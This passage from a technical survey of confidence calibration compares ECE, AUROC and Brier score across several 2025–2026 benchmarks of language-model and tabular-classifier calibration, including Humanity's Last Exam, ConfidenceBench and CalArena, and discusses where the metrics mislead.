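AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A model that gives every answer the same confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as for random numbers. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged but could greatly increase ECE. A model that states 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong has a perfect AUROC of 1, but if half its answers are right, its ECE is about 0.49.

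AUROC depends on the questions too. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, then states 50% on 100 hard ones and gets 50 right. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each set but 0.74 over all 200 questions, although its confidence only distinguishes the easy set from the hard one. Averaging the AUROCs of separate datasets, instead of pooling their answers, avoids this.

### Round numbers and bins

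Models rarely spread their stated confidences evenly. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) audited AI agents that answer questions. GPT-5.6-sol stated 90 to 100% confidence in almost all its answers, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the range. The audited models often stated 90 to 100% confidence but were right far less often than that.

When most stated confidences are one of a few round numbers, moving a bin edge can change ECE, as it did for GPT-5.2 on MMLU. Two programs that use the same ten equal-width bins can also give different ECEs if they put a confidence that falls on an edge into different bins. Suppose a model states 90% for half its answers and 100% for the rest, and is right 95% and 93% of the time, respectively. If the top bin includes 0.90, it holds every answer, so mean confidence is 0.95, accuracy is 0.94 and ECE is 0.01. If 0.90 belongs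 to the bin below, the underconfidence at 90% no longer offsets the overconfidence at 100%, and ECE is 0.06.

Equal-mass bins handle ties poorly. If 600 of 1,000 answers state 95% confidence, ten bins of 100 must split those identical predictions arbitrarily among at least six bins. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy due to chance is 0.7 percentage points if the 600 stay together and 1.7 if they are split into six. Using one bin for each distinct confidence value is better when most values have plenty of answers, because it avoids arbitrary edges and keeps overconfidence at one value from canceling underconfidence at another.

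### A benchmark of confidence estimators for reasoning models

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, January 2026) compares more than ten ways of estimating confidence. Its data consist of 347,496 answers, each with its reasoning, from six open models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. Trainable estimators learned from 10,000 questions in ten datasets. The test used 51,951 questions from six other datasets: MATH, FinQA (finance), MedMCQA (medicine), LegalBench (law), and the general collections MMLU-Pro and BBH. GPT-5-nano graded the open-ended answers.

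Many of the estimators split the reasoning into chunks, such as a calculation or a check of an earlier step. The table shows averages over datasets and models, with the best value in each column in bold.

| Estimator | What it uses | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YVCE | The model's stated confidence | 0.279 | 0.307 | 0.603 |
| PHSV | A probe on one chunk at a time | 0.197 | 0.251 | 0.598 |
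| TLCC-Conv | Token-probability statistics | 0.178 | 0.222 | 0.639 |
| SFHS-Conv | Activations from all chunks in sequence | 0.165 | 0.222 | 0.653 |
| GNN-SB-GCN | A graph linking chunks in order | 0.150 | 0.216 | 0.653 |
| GNN-SB-GraphSAGE | The same graph, another network | 0.154 | 0.217 | 0.659 |
| GNN-SR-Transformer | A graph with logical and semantic links | 0.175 | **0.208** | 0.656 |
| GNN-CD | Changes in a probe's confidence | 0.174 | 0.223 | 0.651 |
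| ETTIN | The full text of the reasoning | 0.160 | 0.217 | **0.672** |
| ETTIN-HGA | The text plus its division into chunks | **0.148** | 0.211 | 0.670 |

A different method leads on each metric, but the table is weak evidence for the persistent trade-off that Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe between calibration and telling right answers from wrong ones. ETTIN-HGA has the best ECE, and its AUROC is only 0.002 below the best, a gap much smaller than the variation between models. Across the ten rows, better ECE tends to go with better AUROC (a rank correlation of about 0.8). Their preliminary experiments are better evidence, because tuning an estimator for AUROC alone often produced very poor calibration. For the main comparison, they tuned on a mixture of the two metrics, with 60% of the weight on AUROC.

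None of the estimators is very good. If a model answers 70% of a dataset's questions correctly, always reporting 0.7 gives a Brier score of 0.21, about the same as the best scores here. An AUROC of 0.67 means that a wrong answer gets higher confidence than a right one in about a third of pairs.

Stated confidence has the worst ECE and nearly the worst AUROC. The ECE comparison is a little unfair, since the trained estimators learned from 10,000 graded questions and stated confidence used none. Platt scaling fitted on those questions might have removed much of the overconfidence, but it could not have improved the AUROC of 0.603, because it would keep the answers in the same order. The benchmark leaves out agreement among samples because generating several long chains of reasoning per question would have taken too much computation, so it doesn't show whether that method would have done better.

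### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested stated confidence in 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 new multiple-choice questions and kept them private, so that no model could have trained on them. There are 50 questions in each of four categories:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
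- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option
- the exact word at a given place in a well-known book
- facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100. The main metric is the Brier score. The baseline is the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence, which is $0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$. Five of the 15 models did worse than this baseline.

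The table shows eight of the models and one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. The third column shows the Brier score each would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| Model | Brier score | Always stating own accuracy | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 0.143 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
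| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 0.208 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 0.179 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 0.208 | 70.5% | 0.083 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 0.214 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 0.190 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 0.212 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 0.247 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 share the lead at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is right more often, while Claude Opus 4.6 gains more from varying its confidence between questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gains nothing from varying its confidence and would have done as well by stating 69% every time.

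ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration diverge substantially. Individual pairs of models support this. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same accuracy, but the second has more than twice the ECE. Over all 15 models, though, the rankings are similar. The rank correlation with accuracy is about 0.91 for the Brier score and 0.81 for ECE. Some agreement is inevitable for the Brier score, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

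The test has only 200 questions, so the small differences between scores mean little. A perfectly calibrated model with 75% accuracy could have an expected ECE of up to 0.08 with ten bins, so the best models' scores are compatible with perfect calibration. The published standard deviations cover repeated runs on the same questions, but not the variation from which 200 questions were chosen. The human volunteer's accuracies in the four categories average 66%, which does not match the reported 70.5%.

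The choice of question categories also affects the scores. On the unknowable questions, strong models usually stated 25% but were right far more often, so they were underconfident, perhaps because the wrong options were easier to rule out than intended. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was also slightly underconfident on these questions, but severely overconfident on spatial and word questions. A test with more unknowable questions would have made it look better calibrated.

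Within a generation, the larger model usually had the better Brier score. The exception was GPT-5 Low, the full-size GPT-5 set to reason less, which scored 0.141, worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and GPT-5 Nano (0.133). Newer models were not always better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models. More recent models than these 15 are already in use, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested two of them in November 2026.

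### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known exam that reports calibration beside accuracy is far harder. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, gathered 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, in subjects from mathematics to classical ballet. About 14% of the questions include an image. The model has to write an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%, and OpenAI's o3-mini judges the answer. The calibration error is the root-mean-square version of ECE:

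$$\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big)^2}$$

With the same bins, it is never lower than ECE. The table combines the first published results with two later leaderboards, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (August 2025) and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* (November 2026). All figures are percentages.

| Model or leaderboard entry | Accuracy | Calibration error |
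|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 paper | 2.7 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2025 paper | 4.1 | 84 |
| o1, 2025 paper | 8.0 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 paper (text questions only) | 8.5 | 73 |
| o3-mini, 2025 paper (text questions only) | 13.4 | 80 |
| Most accurate, August 2025 | 25.3 | 50 |
| Most accurate, November 2026 | 54.8 | 39 |
| Second, November 2026 | 46.5 | 20 |
| Third, November 2026 | 46.4 | 51 |

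Higher accuracy alone could explain much of the fall in calibration error. A model that always stated 94% confidence would have an error of about 81 at o3-mini's accuracy and 39 at the latest leader's, almost exactly the published values. The second and third entries are better evidence that models differ in calibration, because they have nearly the same accuracy but one has an error of 20 and the other 51.

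In the first results, leaving out the image questions changed the calibration error by at most two points for the six models that could take both text and image questions. This is a weak test of whether images affect calibration, because the full set and the text-only set share 86% of their questions.

The way Phan and colleagues chose the questions raises the calibration error. They accepted a question for human review only if leading models failed it, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter. A perfectly calibrated model that answered 10,000 questions with 90% confidence would get about 1,000 wrong. On an exam made up of only those 1,000 questions, its accuracy would be zero and its calibration error 90%. Phan and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 to filter the questions, so these models' calibration errors of 83% to 89% are weak evidence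 of how well calibrated they are on ordinary questions.

Later models were not used to filter the questions, yet the calibration errors published for the ten most accurate entries in November 2026 range from 20 to 57. Direct selection of questions that those models got wrong can't explain these errors. Phan and colleagues argue that a model should lower its confidence when a question is beyond its ability. On this exam, most models don't do so enough.

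Mistakes in the answer key also contribute to measured overconfidence. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public questions or answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed only 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on average with the revised version, and 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If a model is overconfident throughout and its stated confidence stays the same, its average overconfidence falls by as much as its accuracy rises.

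A new version of the exam can also raise the error. Scale Labs announced in September 2026 that HLE-Rolling, an updated version, had replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Scores from different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

Phan and colleagues treat high calibration error as a sign that models make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) disputes this with two extreme cases. A model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong, even though it invented every one, and 100% if all its answers are right.

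### Low ECE from weak predictors

Less extreme versions of the first case occur in practice. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tested whether language models can recognise true statements in eight languages. They compare how probable a statement $y$ is after a text introducing a true claim, $q_1(y)$, and after one introducing a false claim, $q_0(y)$. The confidence that it is true is

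$$\sigma\big(\log q_1(y) - \log q_0(y) + \alpha\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability and $\alpha$ is the log-odds of truth before seeing the statement. If true and false claims are equally common, $\alpha$ is zero. The table shows averages over 12 pairs of models for four of the languages.

| Language | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.158 | 0.231 | 0.778 |
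| French | 0.131 | 0.240 | 0.714 |
| Thai | 0.064 | 0.246 | 0.601 |
| Hindi | 0.060 | 0.248 | 0.581 |

The method has its lowest ECE in Hindi, although that is where it is worst at telling true from false. Its Brier score in Hindi is almost 0.25, the score it would get by always answering 0.5. Srey and colleagues conclude that the ECE is low partly because the method's confidences stay close to the middle of the range. All the other methods they tested also did poorly in Hindi and Thai, so the models probably hold less usable knowledge in these languages.

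Ozaki and colleagues looked for phrases in a model's reasoning that accompany high confidence, then instructed the model to avoid them. For a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, this cut ECE from 0.245 to 0.079. But accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.1%, about what guessing would achieve, AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.528, and the Brier score got worse. The instruction lowered ECE for seven of the nine models tested but improved the Brier score for only five. The general claim that suppressing such phrases calibrates models without hurting performance therefore doesn't hold for every model.

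### Does calibration hold on new questions?

Srey and colleagues also made new question sets from old questions by varying the share of false statements from 10% to 90%. With $\alpha$ fixed at zero, ECE rose from about 0.1 on the balanced set to 0.4 at the extreme, because the correct confidence depends on the share of true statements. If a statement is three times as probable after the "true" introduction, its confidence should be 0.75 when half of all statements are true, but 0.25 when only a tenth are true, since the odds become 3 to 9. Setting $\alpha$ to the correct value reduced ECE to as little as 0.04 and left AUROC unchanged. This requires knowing the share of true statements, which a user with a new set of questions usually doesn't know.

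A change of subject is harder to correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained on medical exam questions from MedQA and tested on others from MedMCQA. Nearly every estimator produced an almost flat reliability curve, so answers with high confidence were hardly more accurate than answers with low confidence. Changing $\alpha$ or a temperature can't fix this. On MMLU-Pro and BBH, the curves were much closer to the diagonal.

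In *CALIBER*, Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems to state its confidence before and after reasoning. On mathematics problems, its ECE was 52.5% lower than that of the best method that states a single confidence. They then tested it on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). It had the best ECE and Brier score on GPQA and TriviaQA and was competitive on SimpleQA. Matching each confidence to its own training target lowered calibration error on all three sets. These comparisons show that a training method's advantage over others can carry over to new subjects, but the model with the lowest ECE may still be overconfident there.

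## A 2026 benchmark that ranks methods by Brier score

A method can lower ECE by making a model less informative, as happened when language models avoided certain phrases in their reasoning. CalArena, which Berta and colleagues released in May 2026, penalises this because it ranks post-hoc methods by how much they improve the Brier score. Its 1,791 experiments, each pairing one trained model with one dataset, make it much larger than earlier comparisons of such methods.

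### Seven benchmarks, mostly of tabular data

| Benchmark | Data | Models | Datasets | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo-binary | Tables, two classes | 8 | 104 | 832 |
| TabArena-binary | Tables, two classes | 11 | 30 | 314 |
| CV-binary | Images, two classes | 9 | 3 | 13 |
| TabRepo-multiclass | Tables, several classes | 8 | 65 | 520 |
| TabArena-multiclass | Tables, several classes | 11 | 8 | 84 |
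| CV-multiclass | Images, several classes | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| ImageNet-multiclass | Images, 1,000 classes | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Tabular data come in rows and columns, like a spreadsheet of patient records. The TabRepo models are established methods such as logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. The TabArena models are newer and include foundation models for tables, such as TabICL. The image predictions come from the release by Kull and colleagues and from the newer networks of Hekler and colleagues.

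Only 41 of the experiments, about 2%, use images, and none uses text. The overall rankings average the results of three benchmarks equally, so images count for more than 2%. In the two-class ranking, 13 image experiments count as much as the 832 from TabRepo.

### Post-hoc improvement

The main measure is post-hoc improvement, the Brier score before correction minus the score after it:

$$\Phi(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(g(f(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

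Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's original prediction for test example $i$, $y_i$ is the outcome, $g$ is the correction, and $\ell$ is the Brier score of one prediction. A positive value means the correction helped.

The argument for this measure is that a correction cannot reduce refinement error, the part of the score that remains once miscalibration is gone. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove that refinement error equals the lowest expected score that any function of the model's outputs can reach. If someone applies $g$ and then another function $h$, the result is still a function of the original outputs, so

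$$\min_h \text{Risk}(h \circ g \circ f) \;\ge\; \min_h \text{Risk}(h \circ f),$$

where Risk is the expected score. The left side is the refinement error after the correction and the right side is the refinement error before it. If $g$ is one-to-one, $h$ can begin by undoing it, and the two sides are equal.

The earlier example of 100 predictions shows both cases. The model was right on 45 of 50 predictions with confidence 0.95 and on 30 of 50 with confidence 0.55.

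| Correction | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score | Post-hoc improvement | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.165 | 0.1675 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 to 0.90, 0.55 to 0.60 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.165 | +0.0025 | 0 |
| 0.95 to 0.60, 0.55 to 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.165 | 0.255 | −0.0875 | 0.30 |
| Both to 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | −0.02 | 0 |

The two one-to-one corrections leave the refinement error at 0.165, even though one of them makes calibration far worse. The constant removes all the calibration error but adds 0.0225 of refinement error, so its post-hoc improvement is negative. ECE is zero for both the good correction and the constant.

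The same theorem implies that the best possible correction improves the expected score by exactly the model's calibration error. Apart from sampling noise, a method's gain is therefore a lower bound on how miscalibrated the model was. A gain near zero can mean that the model needed no correction, that the method missed the errors, or that a loss of refinement cancelled an improvement in calibration.

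### Win rates

Average gains depend heavily on a few badly calibrated models, so the main rankings use win rates. A method's win rate on an experiment is the share of its competitors it beats. If it beats 15 of 19, its win rate is 0.79. The uncorrected model also counts as a competitor, which shows whether a typical method is better than doing nothing.

Win rates don't measure how much better one method is than another, and they depend on which methods are compared. For example, structured matrix scaling has the highest win rate on TabRepo-multiclass, but CatBoost, a boosted-tree classifier trained here as a correction, has a slightly larger average improvement (0.0065 against 0.0063).

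Berta and colleagues bootstrap 95% confidence intervals. They resample whole datasets for both TabRepo benchmarks and TabArena-binary, because results for different models on the same dataset are related. The other benchmarks have too few datasets for this, so they resample individual experiments. The intervals from resampling experiments probably understate the uncertainty about new datasets, and the ImageNet interval covers only variation between eight models on one dataset.

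### Small gains on tables, large gains on images

| Benchmark | Highest win rate | Largest average Brier improvement, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| TabRepo-binary | Spline, quadratic and beta, close together | Quadratic, 0.0036 ± 0.0039 |
| TabArena-binary | The same three | Quadratic, 0.0025 ± 0.0047 |
| CV-binary | Platt scaling | Venn-Abers, 0.0348 ± 0.0165 |
| TabRepo-multiclass | Structured matrix scaling | CatBoost, 0.0065 ± 0.0064 |
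| TabArena-multiclass | Spline, structured matrix and vector scaling, about level | Spline, 0.0003 ± 0.0005 |
| CV-multiclass | Structured matrix scaling | Structured matrix scaling, 0.0517 ± 0.0182 |
| ImageNet-multiclass | Ensemble temperature scaling | Ensemble temperature scaling, 0.0042 ± 0.0024 |

Quadratic scaling adds a squared term to Platt scaling, giving $\sigma(cz^2 + az + b)$. Beta calibration replaces the logit with separate multiples of $\log p$ and $\log(1-p)$, so it can correct probabilities near 0 and near 1 differently. Venn-Abers fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, once with the case labeled positive and once with it labeled negative, and combines the two resulting probabilities.

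On TabRepo-binary, the uncorrected model has a win rate of about 0.5, and the best methods reach only about 0.6. The TabRepo-binary models probably had little miscalibration to remove, since most of them were trained with early stopping on validation log loss. On TabArena-binary, the top three methods exceed 0.7.

Correction matters much more for images. The uncorrected networks have win rates below 0.2 on both computer vision benchmarks, while Platt scaling exceeds 0.8 with two classes and structured matrix scaling reaches nearly 0.95 with more than two.

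Implementation also affects the results. Applying Platt scaling to probabilities instead of logits, as one common software package does, cuts its average gain on CV-binary from 0.0339 to 0.0108. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) also reports a large difference between implementations of temperature scaling. On multiclass TabRepo data, the original 2017 code raised the Brier score by 0.0112 because its fitting procedure failed to converge, while two other implementations lowered it by 0.0024. The 2017 code's developers have since fixed the problem.

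General-purpose classifiers mostly did worse than dedicated calibration methods, even though they used cross-validation to decide when to stop training and the other methods ran with default settings. CatBoost did better on TabRepo-binary when Berta and colleagues made its trees shallower and prevented its output from falling as the original probability rose.

### More classes and the ImageNet results

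Among the methods that correct one class at a time, spline calibration is the best on average. It beats structured matrix scaling more often than not on TabRepo datasets with three classes, but structured matrix scaling wins more often when the comparison also includes datasets with four, five and six classes.

On CV-multiclass, which includes CIFAR-100, spline calibration has a much lower win rate than structured matrix scaling, which corrects all classes together. But correcting all classes together isn't enough to do well. Temperature scaling also does this, and its average gain on these datasets (0.0409) is smaller than that of Platt scaling applied to one class at a time (0.0452), which has two parameters per class.

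Many methods are too slow to run on ImageNet. Structured matrix scaling would need about a million parameters, and the slower one-class-at-a-time methods would need 1,000 separate fits. Among the ten remaining entries, ensemble temperature scaling has a win rate of almost 1.0. All the one-class-at-a-time methods except Platt scaling make the Brier score worse.

Histogram binning with equal-mass bins lowers accuracy on ImageNet by 73.7 percentage points, yet it also lowers ECE by 0.028. With ten bins per class, the top bin holds 10% of the images, but each class accounts for only about 0.1% of them. Even if the top goldfish bin contains every goldfish image, only about 1% of its images show goldfish, so binning changes a goldfish probability of 0.99 to about 0.01. A typical image falls into the top bin for around 100 classes, which then have nearly equal probabilities, so accuracy collapses.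 ECE can still fall because confidence collapses too, and ECE measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Fitting a method to raw logits instead of log-probabilities can also change its result. CalArena fits every method to probabilities or their logarithms, because many models provide nothing else. In a separate test on ImageNet, vector scaling fitted to raw logits never improved on the uncorrected model and did much worse than the version fitted to log-probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it can change the probabilities after vector scaling. For example, logits of (3, 1) and (13, 11) both give a top probability of 0.88, but if vector scaling multiplies the second logit by 1.1, the top probabilities become 0.87 and 0.71.

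### Why structured matrix scaling doesn't overfit

Structured matrix scaling has as many parameters as plain matrix scaling, plus a temperature. It applies temperature scaling first and then adjusts the resulting log-probabilities $z$:

$$\hat q = \text{softmax}\big((I + D + M)\,z + b\big)$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, $D$ holds one adjustment per class on its diagonal, $M$ holds the off-diagonal entries that link different classes, and $b$ holds the offsets. If $D$, $M$ and $b$ are all zero, the method is just temperature scaling. With $K$ classes and $n$ held-out examples, the fit minimises log loss plus the penalty

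$$\frac{K}{n}\lVert b\rVert^2 + \frac{K}{n}\lVert D\rVert^2 + \frac{K(K-1)}{n}\lVert M\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. With 5,000 held-out images, the multiplier on $M$ is 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 1.98 for CIFAR-100, or 110 times as large. The method therefore stays close to temperature scaling when data are scarce and approaches full matrix scaling when they are plentiful. Scaling by temperature first also makes the penalty work similarly for very confident and less confident models.

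The table shows the change in log loss after correction for two of the older networks. Negative values are improvements.

| Network and dataset | Temperature | Structured matrix | Plain matrix | Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | −0.149 | **−0.155** | −0.146 | −0.149 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | −0.023 | **−0.080** | −0.077 | −0.076 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | −0.602 | **−0.608** | +35.361 | +0.400 |
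| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | −0.134 | **−0.273** | +8.204 | +0.166 |

Plain matrix scaling works well with 10 classes and fails with 100, as it did in 2017. The structured version avoids this failure, but its advantage over temperature scaling is tiny for ResNet-110. LeNet-5 benefits much more, so its errors must differ between classes in ways that one temperature can't correct.

Dirichlet calibration also has a penalty, but it weakens on each off-diagonal entry as the number of classes grows. When Berta and colleagues searched for good settings, penalties that grow with the number of parameters generally did better. However, the comparison puts Dirichlet calibration at a disadvantage because it fixes the penalty strength at 0.001, whereas Kull and colleagues tuned it for each network.

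CalArena comes from the same researchers as structured matrix scaling, structured vector scaling and quadratic scaling, all of which rank near the top. The researchers had searched for penalty settings on 33 of the 65 multiclass TabRepo datasets that CalArena uses. On the other 32, the tuned settings did no better than setting every constant to 1, so they kept the constants at 1. Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the method's success. The search also used no image data, on which the method does best.

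### How ECE and the Brier score rank the same methods

Berta and colleagues also report the average change in ECE with 15 bins, using top-label ECE for multiclass problems. The ranks below order 20 entries, or 10 for ImageNet, by average improvement.

| Benchmark and method | Brier rank | ECE rank | Brier improvement | ECE improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo-binary, quadratic scaling | 1 | 13 | +0.0036 | +0.0092 |
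| TabRepo-binary, equal-mass histogram binning | 20 | 1 | −0.0044 | +0.0244 |
| TabArena-binary, scaling-binning | 19 | 1 | −0.0025 | +0.0131 |
| CV-binary, BBQ | 17 | 1 | +0.0069 | +0.0395 |
| TabRepo-multiclass, BBQ | 14 | 1 | 0.0000 | +0.0139 |
| CV-multiclass, structured matrix scaling | 1 | 1 | +0.0517 | +0.0887 |
| ImageNet, equal-mass histogram binning | 10 | 5 | −0.6506 | +0.0284 |

Binning methods have the best ECE on four of the seven benchmarks, partly because ECE also groups predictions into bins. A method with ten possible outputs also fills at most ten of ECE's 15 bins, so chance adds less to its measured error. Unlike ECE, the Brier score penalizes the loss of information caused by binning.

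The two rankings have a rank correlation of −0.35 on TabRepo-binary, 0.48 on TabRepo-multiclass and 0.84 on CV-multiclass. They agree most where the uncorrected models have large errors, because removing those errors improves both measures. When there is little to correct, the side effects of each method matter more.

Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth corrections are better than binning, and cite the advantage of centred isotonic regression, which joins the steps of ordinary isotonic regression with straight lines. On tabular data, the centred version improves the Brier score more on average, by 0.0030 against 0.0023 on TabRepo-binary. On images, the ordinary version improves it more, by 0.0302 against 0.0260 for two classes and 0.0416 against 0.0408 for several. The results for histogram binning are stronger evidence that smooth corrections are better.

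### What the rankings leave open

CalArena runs each method with fixed settings, so it measures how well the defaults work. Methods such as Dirichlet calibration might rank higher with tuning, but the repeated fitting would take too long for slower methods. The image results cover few datasets and no shifted versions of them, so they don't show which methods remain useful when the data change.

The Brier score measures full calibration, so the method that improves it most may not be the best for top-label calibration. On CV-multiclass, temperature scaling ranks eighth by average Brier improvement but fourth by top-label ECE. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (Popordanoska, Gruber and Tiulpin, 2023) suggests choosing a post-hoc method according to the calibration error that matters for the task. Rankings can also differ between two proper scores.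 On ImageNet, ensemble temperature scaling improves the Brier score most, but structured vector scaling and ordinary temperature scaling improve log loss more.

Post-hoc improvement is also unsuitable for comparing models. If a method improves one network's Brier score by 0.05 and another's by 0.01, the first may still be worse calibrated afterwards. The final Brier scores wouldn't show which network is better calibrated either, because they also depend on how well each network separates the classes.

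### A second study of binary tabular data

Manokhin and Grønhaug's *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, published in January 2026, compared 21 classifiers and five corrections on the 30 two-class TabArena datasets, training and testing on five splits of each.

One of the 21 classifiers ignores its input and always predicts the overall class frequencies. It had the best average rank, 3.16, on an index that measures distance from the diagonal of a reliability diagram, but only three classifiers tended to do worse on log loss. This illustrates the familiar objection to ECE that a classifier can score well without distinguishing between inputs.

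Venn-Abers reduced log loss by 14.2% on average and the Brier score by 4.1%. Beta calibration was close behind, at 13.7% and 3.9%, and improved both scores more often. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7% but slightly raised log loss. The same happens on TabRepo-binary, where isotonic regression improves the Brier score by 0.0023 but worsens log loss by 0.16. Isotonic regression can assign zero probability to an outcome that then occurs, and log loss has no upper limit on the penalty for that error.

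Beta calibration does well in both studies, but Venn-Abers ranks only ninth by average Brier improvement on TabArena-binary. The choice of models may explain its rank. Manokhin and Grønhaug included weak classifiers such as naive Bayes, whose probabilities need more correction, while CalArena took only strong classifiers from TabArena. Venn-Abers also did well on CV-binary, where errors were large before correction.

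*Classifier Calibration at Scale* is less favourable to correcting strong models. Three strong classifiers, TabICL, CatBoost and the Explainable Boosting Machine, had better average ranks by log loss without correction than with it. However, the corrected versions had less training data, because Manokhin and Grønhaug set some aside to fit the correction. They note that this makes it hard to attribute the change to the correction, and they ran no significance tests. CalArena isolates the effect of the correction by using the same trained model before and after it. Manokhin and Grønhaug's design is closer to the situation of someone with a small dataset, who has to take the calibration examples from the training data.
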